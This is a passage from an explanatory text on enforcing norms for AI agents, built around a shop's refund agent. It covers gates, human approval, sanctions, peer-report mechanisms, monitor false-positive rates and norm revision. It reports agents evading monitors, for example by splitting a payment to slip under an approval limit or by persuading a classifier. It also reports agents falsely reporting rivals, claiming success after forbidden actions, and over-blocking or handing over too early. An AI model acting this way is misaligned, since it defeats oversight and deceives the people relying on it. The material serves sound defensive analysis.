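The tests used public collections of tasks, including two in which a model plays a customer and the agent has to follow a company's policy. Those two resemble the refund agent's work. In the 114 telephone-support tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts rose from 39 to 56 per cent, and all eight models improved. In the 50 airline tasks, the average rose only from 57 to 60 per cent, with four of the six models improving and two getting worse.

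Some of the gain may come from the second chance itself. The researchers also tested sending back every proposed change to a record once, even when nothing was wrong with it. On the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 26 per cent of tasks in all three attempts when nothing was sent back, 28 per cent when every change was, and 40 per cent with the real checks. For a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, sending back every change helped as much as the real checks, and so did sending changes back at random. The content of the feedback therefore matters for some models, while others benefit mainly from having to try again.

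The improvement in telephone support disappeared when a different model played the customer. The researchers also examined 101 incorrect changes to records and found that 42 of them broke none of the system's rules, which expressed the company's policy and not what the customer had asked for. Similarly, a 50-euro refund for the wrong item would break none of the shop's norms.

JevAct also limits how often it blocks an agent. It sends back at most two proposals to change a record, then carries out the next one without checking it. This keeps a mistaken check from blocking the agent forever, but a persistent agent could still pay the 340 euros on its third attempt. The shop can give the agent reasons each time it rejects a refund over the limit, but it should reject every such refund, however many times the agent tries.

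A detailed reason for blocking an action might also help an agent evade the rule. If the gate's reply includes the rule that payments above 200 euros need approval, an agent determined to finish its task could split a 340-euro payment into two of 170 euros. A better reply gives only the permitted next step, such as asking a manager.

### Undoing an action

The shop doesn't need to check every action in advance if it can easily reverse mistakes. If the agent marks the wrong order as refunded, the shop can restore the earlier entry. It may be able to cancel a payment before the bank carries it out, but afterwards it has to ask the customer to send the money back. If the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger, the shop can't undo the disclosure.

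Undoing an action reduces the harm, but the violation still happened. Ligatti and colleagues make this point about access rules: once a program has opened a forbidden file, nothing it does afterwards can make it compliant. The trace should therefore include both the action and its reversal. The agent also needs to be told about the reversal, or it may tell a customer that her payment is on its way after a shop has cancelled it.

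The shop can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. If outgoing emails wait for ten minutes, a slower monitor or an employee has time to cancel one. In Ligatti and colleagues' terms, the monitor suppresses the email and inserts it later. Most customers won't notice a ten-minute delay when the limit for an answer is 24 hours, but it would be too long for a live chat.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that control robots. It checks each action before it starts, monitors it while it runs, and can interrupt it, roll it back or hand control to a person. In 1,000 simulated trials, the system stopped 96 per cent of unauthorised actions and recovered in 91 per cent of cases without breaking its policies. The tests didn't involve real robots, which may be harder to return to a safe position.

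### Sending the decision to a person

A gate can also hold an action and ask someone. In the shop, this means passing the 340-euro request to a manager, which takes more than a message saying "Approve?". A sound procedure would have these parts:

- The manager receives the order, the amount, the complaint and the reason for the hold.
- The answer applies only to that request.
- The gate checks the request again before paying, since a colleague may have refunded the order in the meantime.
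- If nobody answers in time, a default applies. For a refund, the default should be refusal, together with an interim reply to the customer.

The default shouldn't always be refusal. If the agent reports that a customer has received a coffee machine with exposed wiring, the shop would want a safety warning to go out even if every manager is asleep. Approval requests also take up people's time and attention, so the shop has to consider staff workload as well as safety when deciding how often to use them.

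An agent can hand a case to a person itself, but it may do so too early. In the telephone-support tasks of *Think Before You Act*, giving up too soon was the main way agents failed. JevAct therefore checked whether the agent had skipped any required step before handing the customer over. But in offline tests on the airline tasks, the check flagged 26 per cent of the handovers in runs that otherwise succeeded, so the researchers switched it off there. The shop should be slow to restrict its agent's access to managers, because a needless handover takes a few minutes of a manager's time, while a wrongly blocked one can leave a customer with an agent that can't help her.

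The design by Qin and colleagues lets people approve actions before they begin and use an override to stop actions already under way. An override helps only if the action is slow enough for someone to notice and react, which is true of many robot movements but of hardly any database changes.

### Physical and other irreversible actions

Suppose the shop's warehouse uses a robot arm to lift returned coffee machines onto a shelf. The monitor allows a lift because the area is empty, but then an employee walks in, and the lift should no longer be allowed. Halting the arm isn't always safe either, because cutting the power might drop the machine on the employee's foot.

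Qin and colleagues argue that physical agents need different treatment because a robot in mid-movement has speed, position and contact with other things, whereas a refused message leaves nothing behind. In simulated trials where conditions changed during an action, the robot continued unsafely every time without their system and 22 per cent of the time with it. The system detected 61 per cent of violations that arose during an action, while the comparison systems, which only checked beforehand, detected none.

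Continuous monitoring is therefore well worth having, but it fails more than one time in five, which is too often to rely on it alone. The check before the action has to leave a margin. If an arm moves slowly enough to stop within a few centimetres, harm is still avoidable, but if it moves too fast, harm may be unavoidable even before the arm hits anyone. Alechina and colleagues compute a list of such doomed states, and the same idea applies here to speed and distance.

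Digital actions can be just as final. The agent can't take back a customer's record once it has emailed it, and it can't restore the only copy of a file it has deleted. A small calculation shows how much stricter the check should be in such cases. Holding an action for review is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability of a violation, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs 2 euros. If undoing a wrong database entry costs 20 euros, review pays only when the risk is above 10 per cent. If a leaked record costs the shop 2,000 euros, it pays when the risk is above 0.1 per cent. The shop should therefore accept many more false alarms before an email than before a change that it can reverse.

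### What sanctions presuppose

A sanction punishes an agent after it breaks a norm instead of preventing the violation. Yan and colleagues designed a programming language that keeps the rules for sanctions separate from the norms, so that a penalty can depend on the circumstances. In one example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and there is no emergency, the system fines her. A second agent, Bob, then has two seconds to collect the fine, and the system removes him if he doesn't. With such rules, the shop could penalise a late answer except on days when its mail server was down.

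Yan and colleagues also describe agents that decide whether to comply by comparing the benefit of a violation with the penalty and the chance of detection. Suppose an agent earns 5 points for closing a complaint quickly with an unapproved refund and loses 20 points if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 70 per cent of violations, the expected loss is 14 points, so the agent does better by complying. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is 4 points, so the agent does better by giving the refund. The shop could raise the penalty to 100 points, but an agent that the monitor flags wrongly would then lose 100 points too.

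This reasoning assumes three things that hold for people and companies more clearly than for language-model agents.

A record of violations has to belong to something that persists, such as the supplier's registered account. The refund agent may start each complaint as a new session with no memory of the last one. Its supplier can also put a different model behind the same name, or offer the same model under a new name.

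A language-model agent usually has no money of its own, and the threat of losing points, tasks or access can deter it only if its instructions or training have made these matter to its choices. Taking away its email tool still restricts it by preventing further emails, even if the threat of losing the tool would not have deterred it.

A deployed model's parameters normally stay the same from one complaint to the next, so a past penalty can change its conduct only if the penalty appears in the text the model reads or the developer uses it in further training. Training that penalises only the violations a monitor detects may favour violations that the monitor misses.

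For the shop, a sanction works mainly through the agent's supplier. If the shop sends the agent fewer complaints to handle after each violation, the supplier loses income and has a reason to improve it. This may be effective but is slow, and it is better suited to violations such as late answers than to leaked records.

### Peer reports among competing agents

Sanctions become more attractive where many companies' agents meet and nobody can screen every agent's actions beforehand. Ye and Steinhardt simulated this situation with competing agents that could report each other. An agent earned nothing more after the system removed it.

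There were three environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- In **social media marketing**, 16 to 64 agents wrote posts to advertise products, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they liked. The norms came from Meta's advertising rules.
- In the **chatbot competition**, pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. The norms came from OpenAI's policies.
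- In the **fishery**, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake with 3,000 fish. Each could catch up to 100 per round, and the fishery collapsed if fewer than 100 fish were left. The norms came from the United Nations' code of conduct for fishing.

Half the agents in each run were badly behaved. Ye and Steinhardt produced them in four ways. One was the further training on bad advice and insecure code, and the other three were increasingly direct instructions, from winning at all costs to using reports as a weapon. They ran each of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent eight times.

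The trained agents filed many false reports only in marketing and the chatbot competition. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that removing any rival helps a marketing agent, whereas a fishing agent gains most from removing those who overfish. Agents instructed to win aggressively reported rivals in the fishery whether or not they overfished. Any report removed its target, so these agents' false reports left hardly anyone in the fishery after three rounds.

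The false reports don't seem specific to one model, since a second model behaved similarly after the same training. More training on the bad material led to more false reports. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

#### Five ways of handling a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. A very small language model (0.6 billion parameters) checked reports in all but the first. The model received the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's stated reason, but not the agent's reasoning.

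1. **Naive** removes every agent that someone reports.
2. **Checked** removes an agent only if the small model confirms the violation.
3. **Backfire** does the same, but also removes the reporter if the small model rejects the report.
4. **RepVote** gives each reporter a reliability score and checks an accusation only when the combined scores of the reporters are high enough.
5. **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but the penalty grows with each false report, so each one takes more valid reports to offset than the one before.

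If *v* is the number of an agent's valid reports and *f* the number of its false ones, the scores are

RepVote: (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

EscRepVote: (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

A new agent starts at 2/3 under both formulas. That is also the threshold for a check, so a single report from a newcomer is enough to trigger one.

An agent that has made 10 valid and 5 false reports has a score of 12/18, or 0.67, under RepVote and can still trigger checks alone. Under EscRepVote, its score is 12/58, or 0.21, and it would need 90 valid reports to make up for the five false ones. An agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones under RepVote and still stay at or above the threshold, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

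#### Results

Ye and Steinhardt counted an agent as a violator if it broke a norm at least once during a run. They measured what share of violators and what share of compliant agents each mechanism removed over time. The scores below combine these two shares. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Marketing, trained | Chatbot, trained | Fishery, trained | Marketing, told to abuse reports | Chatbot, told to abuse reports | Fishery, told to abuse reports |
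|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Checking reports helped in almost every case, with Checked beating Naive in 11 of the 12 combinations and equalling it in the other. Backfire worked very well against agents directly ordered to abuse the system, because they filed so many false reports that it soon removed them. Against the trained agents in the chatbot competition, it did worse than chance. Well-behaved agents sometimes made mistaken reports, the small model sometimes rejected correct ones, and Backfire removed the reporter in both cases.

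EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, with a lowest score of 1.77, and it needed less checking than the Checked mechanism in 8 of them. A reporter that makes a false report loses influence but is never removed for it, so honest mistakes do less damage. In the marketing environment with aggressive agents, EscRepVote and Backfire removed about the same share of violators by the end, but Backfire removed roughly twice the share of compliant agents that EscRepVote did. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism had half the false positive rate of the naive one at the same true positive rate.

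Small differences in these scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran some of the EscRepVote experiments with four repetitions instead of eight, the score for trained agents in marketing rose from 2.76 to 3.40, and the score for aggressive agents in the chatbot competition fell from 3.93 to 3.13. The evidence that EscRepVote avoids disasters is stronger than the evidence that it beats RepVote in any one setting.

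#### From the simulation to a real platform

Escalating penalties have a drawback that may not appear within 15 rounds. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, an agent's score eventually falls to zero if it keeps making a fixed share of false reports, however small. This applies even to honest agents that make mistakes. An honest agent that is wrong in 5 per cent of its reports has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. The most active honest reporters would therefore slowly lose their influence. A platform could avoid this by letting old mistakes expire, but that would also help patient abusers.

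The simulated populations were also fixed, so a removed agent couldn't return. On a real platform, an agent with a score of 0.21 could open a new account and start again at 0.67. The mechanism therefore depends on identities that are hard to replace, such as accounts that require a deposit or a verified company.

The study provides more evidence about removing bad agents than about deterring them. Agents were warned in their instructions that they could lose their place for violations, but the trained agents broke norms anyway. After each round, agents learned who had been removed, but not who had reported whom or which reports had passed the check, so they had little chance to learn that false reports were reducing their influence. The study did not test milder penalties, such as a temporary loss of access.

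In early trials of the chatbot competition, agents seldom reported anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to consider whether the last opponent deserved a report. Without it, real agents might report far fewer violations. Real populations also don't divide neatly into good and bad halves. None of the simulated agents had instructions to mislead the small model that checks the reports, but a capable adversary could try to do so.

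The shop doesn't need peer reports for its own refund agent, because it controls the tools and can check each call directly. But an online marketplace where hundreds of sellers run their own agents can read only what those agents publish, not their traces. It could use peer reports to choose which agents to examine, and remove an agent only after confirming the violation from its own records.

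## What enforcement costs in autonomy and useful work

Suppose the customer with the broken coffee machine asks the refund agent to have a courier collect it, and a gate blocks the agent's email to the courier. The block can cause three kinds of loss. The agent has one fewer plan available, because it can't arrange the collection itself. The shop may have one fewer completed task, if the agent finds no other way to get the machine back. The customer has less control, because she asked for a collection and gets a return label instead.

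One kind of loss can occur without the others. If a label works as well as a courier, the agent has fewer plans to choose from, but the shop still gets its machine back. If the blocked email would have sent the customer's record to a stranger, blocking it restricts the agent but gives the customer more control over her data.

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* gives a definition for the first kind of loss. Viol(*N*) is the set of all possible paths, or courses of events, that break at least one norm in the set *N*. One set of norms is more restrictive than another if it rules out all the same paths and some others as well:

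Viol(*N*₁) ⊃ Viol(*N*₂)

By this definition, a refund limit of 100 euros is more restrictive than one of 200. But a limit of 100 euros without an email norm can't be ranked against a limit of 200 euros with one, because each rules out paths that the other allows. The definition also doesn't measure how valuable the excluded paths were. The shop may lose nothing when a thousand ways of leaking an address are ruled out, but the agent can't complete its task if the only way of reaching a customer is ruled out.

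### Severe fines and reliable blocks

Many researchers on multi-agent systems hold that sanctions preserve agents' autonomy and that regimentation, which makes violations impossible, reduces it. Yan and colleagues build their sanctioning language on this view. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues argue that regimentation restricts agents unnecessarily in open systems, where agents come and go and the designer doesn't know how they work internally.

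A model from the same research group shows why the claim is too simple. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019), each car has a preferred speed and a budget, which is the most it would pay in fines to drive at that speed. A car has a reason to break the speed limit as long as the fine is within its budget. In one example, 60 per cent of agents would pay up to 2, another 30 per cent up to 3, and the remaining 10 per cent nothing.

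| Fine | Agents with a reason to violate the norm |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | None |

Under the paper's definitions, an agent will pay a fine equal to its budget, so full compliance requires a fine above the highest budget, which is 3 here. At one point, however, the paper states that a fine of 3 is enough.

With a fine of 4, no car would speed, though every car still could. The traffic would look the same if a device in each car made speeding impossible. A sanction can even restrict an agent more than a block does. Suppose the shop took away the refund agent's email tool after any suspected leak. An agent that responded to this threat would have a reason to avoid emailing customers at all. It would not have that reason if a gate blocked only the suspicious emails.

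Sanctions still have one advantage, which the model leaves out because its agents have fixed budgets. An agent can break the norm and accept the penalty in a case nobody foresaw. If the coffee machine has exposed wiring and the courier is already on the way, emailing a warning may be worth a fine. A gate would block the email unless someone had written an exception. Sanctions only have this advantage if the agent weighs the penalty against the emergency, which language-model agents may not do.

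Reliably blocking some actions can also give an agent more autonomy in others. If the payment system blocks every unapproved refund above 200 euros, managers have less reason to review smaller refunds and can let the agent handle them on its own.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier so that users don't have to approve each step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the mode also suspends some permissions users had granted, such as a rule letting the agent run any Python program, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The agent therefore has more freedom in most of its work but less in the riskiest part. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the mode ship about 25 per cent more code changes. Those customers chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from the rest.

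Judging how much autonomy an agent has requires looking at all its permissions and penalties together. Knowing only whether a particular norm blocks an action or penalizes it helps very little.

### The threshold for blocking

A monitor is seldom certain that an action is a violation, so someone has to decide how much suspicion justifies a block. Let *p* be the probability that the action is a violation, *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a permitted action, and *H* the harm of letting a violation through. A block costs *B* only if the action was permitted, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *pH*. Blocking is cheaper when

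*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so the shop should block even an action that is 97 per cent likely to be harmless.

A monitor with many false alarms can therefore still be worth using if violations do enough harm. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, the monitor caught 95 of the 100 violations, but only 9 per cent of its alarms were right. That is still above the 2 per cent threshold, so the shop should block on every alarm. The 999 wrongful blocks would do 999 units of harm and the five missed violations 250, for a total of 1,249, compared with 5,000 without the monitor. If a violation did only 5 units of harm, the threshold would be 17 per cent, and blocking on every alarm would do 1,024 units of harm, compared with 500 without the monitor.

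The formula requires an actual probability, which few monitors provide, and accurate cost estimates. Much of the harm from a leaked record falls on the customer, so a shop that counts only its own losses will set *H* too low and block too little.

Kaptein and colleagues instead propose that an organisation get as much value as it can from its agents' completed tasks while keeping the expected number of violations within a risk budget. They point out that blocking every task would satisfy any budget but produce no useful work. A budget of 0.1 means that the organisation tolerates, on average, 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment. Managers may find this easier to set than a price for each kind of harm, but a plain count treats a late answer and a leaked record alike. Kaptein and colleagues say that an organisation can add a separate cost for each kind of violation, but managers would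 then have to set those prices again.

### How wrongful blocks accumulate

An agent that makes many tool calls gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. If the false positive rate per step is *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a compliant task of *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent per step, a task of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The table also includes the two rates Anthropic measured for auto mode, 0.4 per cent for the full system and 8.5 per cent for its fast filter alone, on the assumption that they apply to every step.

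| False positive rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

To keep the risk for a 100-step task below 5 per cent, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.05 per cent, or roughly one error in 2,000 permitted actions.

Real errors are rarely independent. A monitor that wrongly blocks one email to a courier will probably block the next one too. In the extreme case, it blocks every step of one task in 100 and no step of the other 99. The error rate per step is still 1 per cent, but only 1 per cent of tasks are affected. The average number of wrongful blocks is the same as if errors were independent, but they fall on fewer tasks, and often on the same customers.

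The effect of accumulated false alarms depends on what happens after a block. If every block ended the task, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step would let only 37 per cent of compliant 100-step tasks finish. Anthropic's software returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software refers the matter to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average. A limit on the total number of blocks therefore needs to grow with the length of the task.

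### Fixed checks that raised task success

Blocking an action can also increase useful work if the action would have ruined the task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a public collection of customer-service tasks. The airline has a written policy on which bookings an agent may cancel or change, but its booking tools carry out any request in the right format. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking gets no error message and may report success. In 78 per cent of the failures the researchers observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error.

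They added four gates between the agent and the tools:

- The cancellation gate checks the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
- The baggage gate checks the number and price of bags.
- The passenger gate stops any change to the number of passengers.
- The reading gate stops changes to a record that the agent hasn't read.

Each gate is a short program that compares the proposed call with the database and uses no model. If it rejects the call, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can plan again. If the gate crashes, the call goes through.

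| Model running the agent | Trials per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

For the smaller model, the gain in the first test was plausibly between 4 and 21 percentage points, and repeating the test gave almost the same result. The share of tasks the model solved in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker, because the plausible range starts just above zero and nobody has repeated the test.

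The gates seem to have caused most of the improvement. Of the 31 additional successes in the first test, 25 came from the 26 tasks in which a gate had blocked something. In one task, the customer lied to get a cancellation that the policy prohibited. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 attempts, while agents without them solved it at most once in 16, because the gate checked the database instead of relying on the customer's story.

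Part of the gain follows from how the benchmark defines success. A run succeeds only if the final database is correct, so a run that ends with a forbidden cancellation fails anyway, and blocking the cancellation can't lower the score. If a shop counted closed complaints instead, its gates might reduce the total.

Reddy and colleagues also compared the calls blocked by five gates with the correct solution to each task, and measured how success changed when they removed each gate from the set. The five included a gate for basic economy fares that they had left out of the main test.

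| Gate | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked | Change in success without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| Reading | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Passenger | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks because its fixed rule contained a mistake, which it repeated. The passenger gate made no errors, yet agents did slightly better without it. That may be chance, or the agents may have failed to find another way after being blocked. The paper credits the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement, but removing that gate lost only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a total gain of 12.

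Other failures came from how agents responded to a block. In one task, the agent kept repeating the rejected call and failed all five attempts. With GPT-5.2, success fell in three tasks where the gates had intervened. In a separate test on shop tasks, gates reduced successes from 40 to 37 out of 64. The shop's tools already refused forbidden requests, so the gates added little protection. A programming error also made the gates reject corrected requests that the tools would have accepted.

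Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks throughout, so the gain on new tasks is unknown. They also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked just as well.

By contrast, the *AgentSpec* rules slightly reduced the number of safe tasks that a household robot completed, and ActGov reduced the number of ordinary tasks that DeepSeek completed by about a fifth. These results are compatible with the airline study. Gates help when the tools accept forbidden requests, the database contains the facts that the rule needs, and agents often try to break the rule. The refund limit meets the first two conditions if the payment tool pays whatever the agent requests. If the payment system already refuses unapproved refunds, a second gate can only add mistakes.

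### Over-blocking in auto mode

The rate at which a monitor blocks permitted actions depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's figure of 0.4 per cent came from its employees' ordinary tool calls. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the product blocked about 20 per cent of permitted actions. According to besthub.dev, the rate was 31.9 per cent among actions that reached the classifier.

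The published counts imply that the classifier checked 69 permitted actions and blocked 22 of them. The other 42 permitted actions passed under general rules without a check, so the overall rate understates how often the classifier wrongly blocked the permitted actions it checked. An administrator whose agents mostly edit code could reasonably expect a rate near Anthropic's figure, but one whose agents clean up shared servers, where an agent's files sit next to a colleague's, should expect many more wrongful blocks.

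The number of blocks alone is a poor measure of how enforcement affects useful work. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10 per cent of its sessions since mid-May included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but establishing that would require checking how many of the refusals were correct.

### What approval prompts are worth

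Anthropic's figures on its own product suggest that asking a person before each risky action often preserves little of the user's control, even though it looks like the option that would preserve the most. In March 2026, the company reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

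If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97 per cent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

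Anthropic designed and reported the experiment and sells the product that did well in it. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code. The result also doesn't show how often auto mode would have blocked the harmless commands in those sessions. These limitations less easily explain the decline over the session.

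If a review costs 2 euros and a leaked record 2,000 euros, as before, and a wrongful block costs 5 euros, then without reviewers the shop should block any email with a leak risk above 5/2,005, or 0.25 per cent. A reviewer who never made mistakes would be the cheapest option for risks between 0.1 and 60 per cent. A reviewer who caught only 13.6 per cent of leaks would never be the cheapest option, even if she never rejected a permitted email, because blocking the email would cost less at risks above about 0.17 per cent and sending it unchecked would cost less at risks below about 0.7 per cent. Managers who see three refund requests a day will probably do better than testers who see 50 prompts an hour, but the shop should measure this with a few planted requests.

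People seem to use their control more when the question is worth their attention. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of requests for single actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users used fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have learned to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, but people who disliked the product may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

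Users may therefore lose little control if they no longer approve each action, as long as they can still approve the plan and stop the agent. They lose more if the monitor doesn't take their requests into account. Anthropic tested several versions of a classifier, and the one that received only the agent's tool calls, not the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The company chose a version that also reads the user's messages but interprets them narrowly. For example, a request to clean up branches in a code repository doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

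### Permissions scaled to risk, sandboxes and appeals

The most direct way to reduce wrongful blocks is to check fewer harmless steps. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also leaves edits inside the project unchecked, because users can review and reverse them. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. The shop with the refund agent could check only payments and outgoing email, leaving order lookups and draft replies unchecked. If 10 of 100 steps need a check and the false positive rate is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one wrongful block falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. The risk is that someone puts a dangerous action in the unchecked group, a mistake that accounted for many of the misses on the ambiguous jobs.

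A sandbox reduces the harm a mistake can do, which raises the blocking threshold. If isolation reduces *H* from 50 to 1 while *B* stays at 1, the shop should block only actions that are more likely than not to be violations. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because people have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The refund agent could test a complicated refund on a copy of the order database, but it would still have to act outside the sandbox to pay the customer.

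An appeal lets someone correct a mistaken block while the task can still succeed. In auto mode, the user can run the blocked command herself or switch to another mode. Administrators can also add prohibitions that the classifier must apply even when a user in their organisation asks for the action. This protects the organisation's data and moves control from the user to her employer.

An appeal should require new evidence. Otherwise, the agent could repeat it until the monitor approves. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the classifier reads, because the agent could otherwise persuade it to make a bad decision. The shop could apply the same principle. If the gate rejects a 340-euro refund because its records show no approval, the agent may ask it to check the approval system again. The agent's claim that a manager agreed by telephone shouldn't change the result, but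 it is a good reason to ask the manager. Someone should also record why each appeal succeeded, since ten successful appeals against the same rule probably mean that the rule is wrong.

### Revising norms in operation

Researchers at Utrecht University have studied how a system can revise its norms from what happens under them. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* gives a simple case. Cars on a 10-kilometre road may not exceed 15 km/h, and the road's designer wants every car to get through within 35 minutes. At 15 km/h the journey takes 40 minutes, so the norm defeats its own purpose. The designer can relax it in three ways:

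- change the condition, so that the limit applies only in heavy traffic
- change the prohibition, for example by raising the limit to 20 km/h
- change the deadline, so that the limit ends halfway along the road

The paper adds that reducing the fine from 10,000 euros to 5 would have a similar effect, because more drivers would ignore the limit. A smaller penalty would be a poor solution for the refund agent, because an agent that follows its written instructions would still obey the norm, like a driver who keeps to 15 km/h. A norm that works only when agents break it puts the most obedient ones at a disadvantage.

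In the 2019 ring-road experiment, the system revised the fine automatically. The road's owners wanted short lap times and few stationary cars. The system used a Bayesian network, a model of how some events change the probability of others, to estimate from the simulation how often these aims were met when cars obeyed the speed limit and when they broke it. It made separate estimates for light and heavy traffic, with and without an obstacle on the road. A higher fine makes sense if the aims are more likely to be met when cars obey, and a lower one if the reverse is true. Dell'Anna and colleagues used these estimates and the cars' budgets to find good fines faster than methods that used neither. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems*, report that their method quickly identified the best revisions in a traffic simulator.

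These methods require an estimate of what the agents want and how much they will pay for it, which the shop doesn't have for a language model. The 2022 method needs only traces with labels. Someone marks each trace as good or bad for the system's aims, and the software compares the labels with what the norm allows:

| | Norm allows the trace | Norm forbids the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Good trace | Correct | Wrongly forbidden |
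| Bad trace | Wrongly allowed | Correct |

The software then generates revised versions of the norm and chooses the one that best fits the labels. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway. The norms governed speed and the distance between vehicles, and the labels combined travel time with carbon dioxide emissions. The revised norms separated good traces from bad ones significantly more accurately than the originals.

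The software looks for a better norm rather than a perfect one because finding a perfect one may take too long. Deciding whether any norm fits all the labels is NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow as the number of cases grows. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) that finding the smallest sufficient change to an existing norm is just as hard.

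The shop could use the same approach for its refund limit, but when its gate blocks a refund, nobody learns whether paying it would have been a mistake. Fines don't create this problem, because a driver who breaks a speed limit still makes the journey and the system can observe whether it went well. The managers' decisions provide some of the missing information. If they approve nearly all refunds for machines that arrived broken, the shop could raise the limit for those cases to 300 euros for a month, check a sample of the payments afterwards, and restore the old limit if too many were wrong.

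The email norm is less suited to automatic revision. Leaks are rare, so the traces would contain few examples of them, and the software would treat a trace containing an unnoticed leak as good. The managers should write any exception for couriers themselves.

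## Bias from the rules, the labels and uneven checking

Bias can enter before a monitor judges any refunds, through the rules, the labelled examples that train a classifier, and the choice of which actions to check. When managers write or revise a norm, they also decide which customers the monitoring will inconvenience, often without noticing.

### Neutral rules with unequal effects

Suppose the shop adds a fraud rule that holds any refund if the customer's address lacks the usual street, house number and postcode. People on farms, in new housing estates and on mobile-home sites often have no house number. The rule doesn't mention them, but it affects them far more than other customers. In this example, fraud is equally common in both groups:

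| | Usual address | Unusual address |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 9,500 | 500 |
| Fraudulent requests | 95 | 5 |
| Fraudulent requests held | 19 | 3 |
| Honest requests held | 188 of 9,405 (2%) | 297 of 495 (60%) |

Customers with unusual addresses make 5 per cent of the requests but receive 61 per cent of the wrongful holds. Exempting them would spare 297 honest customers and let three more frauds through. The exemption would be worthwhile unless a fraud costs about a hundred times as much as a wrongful hold.

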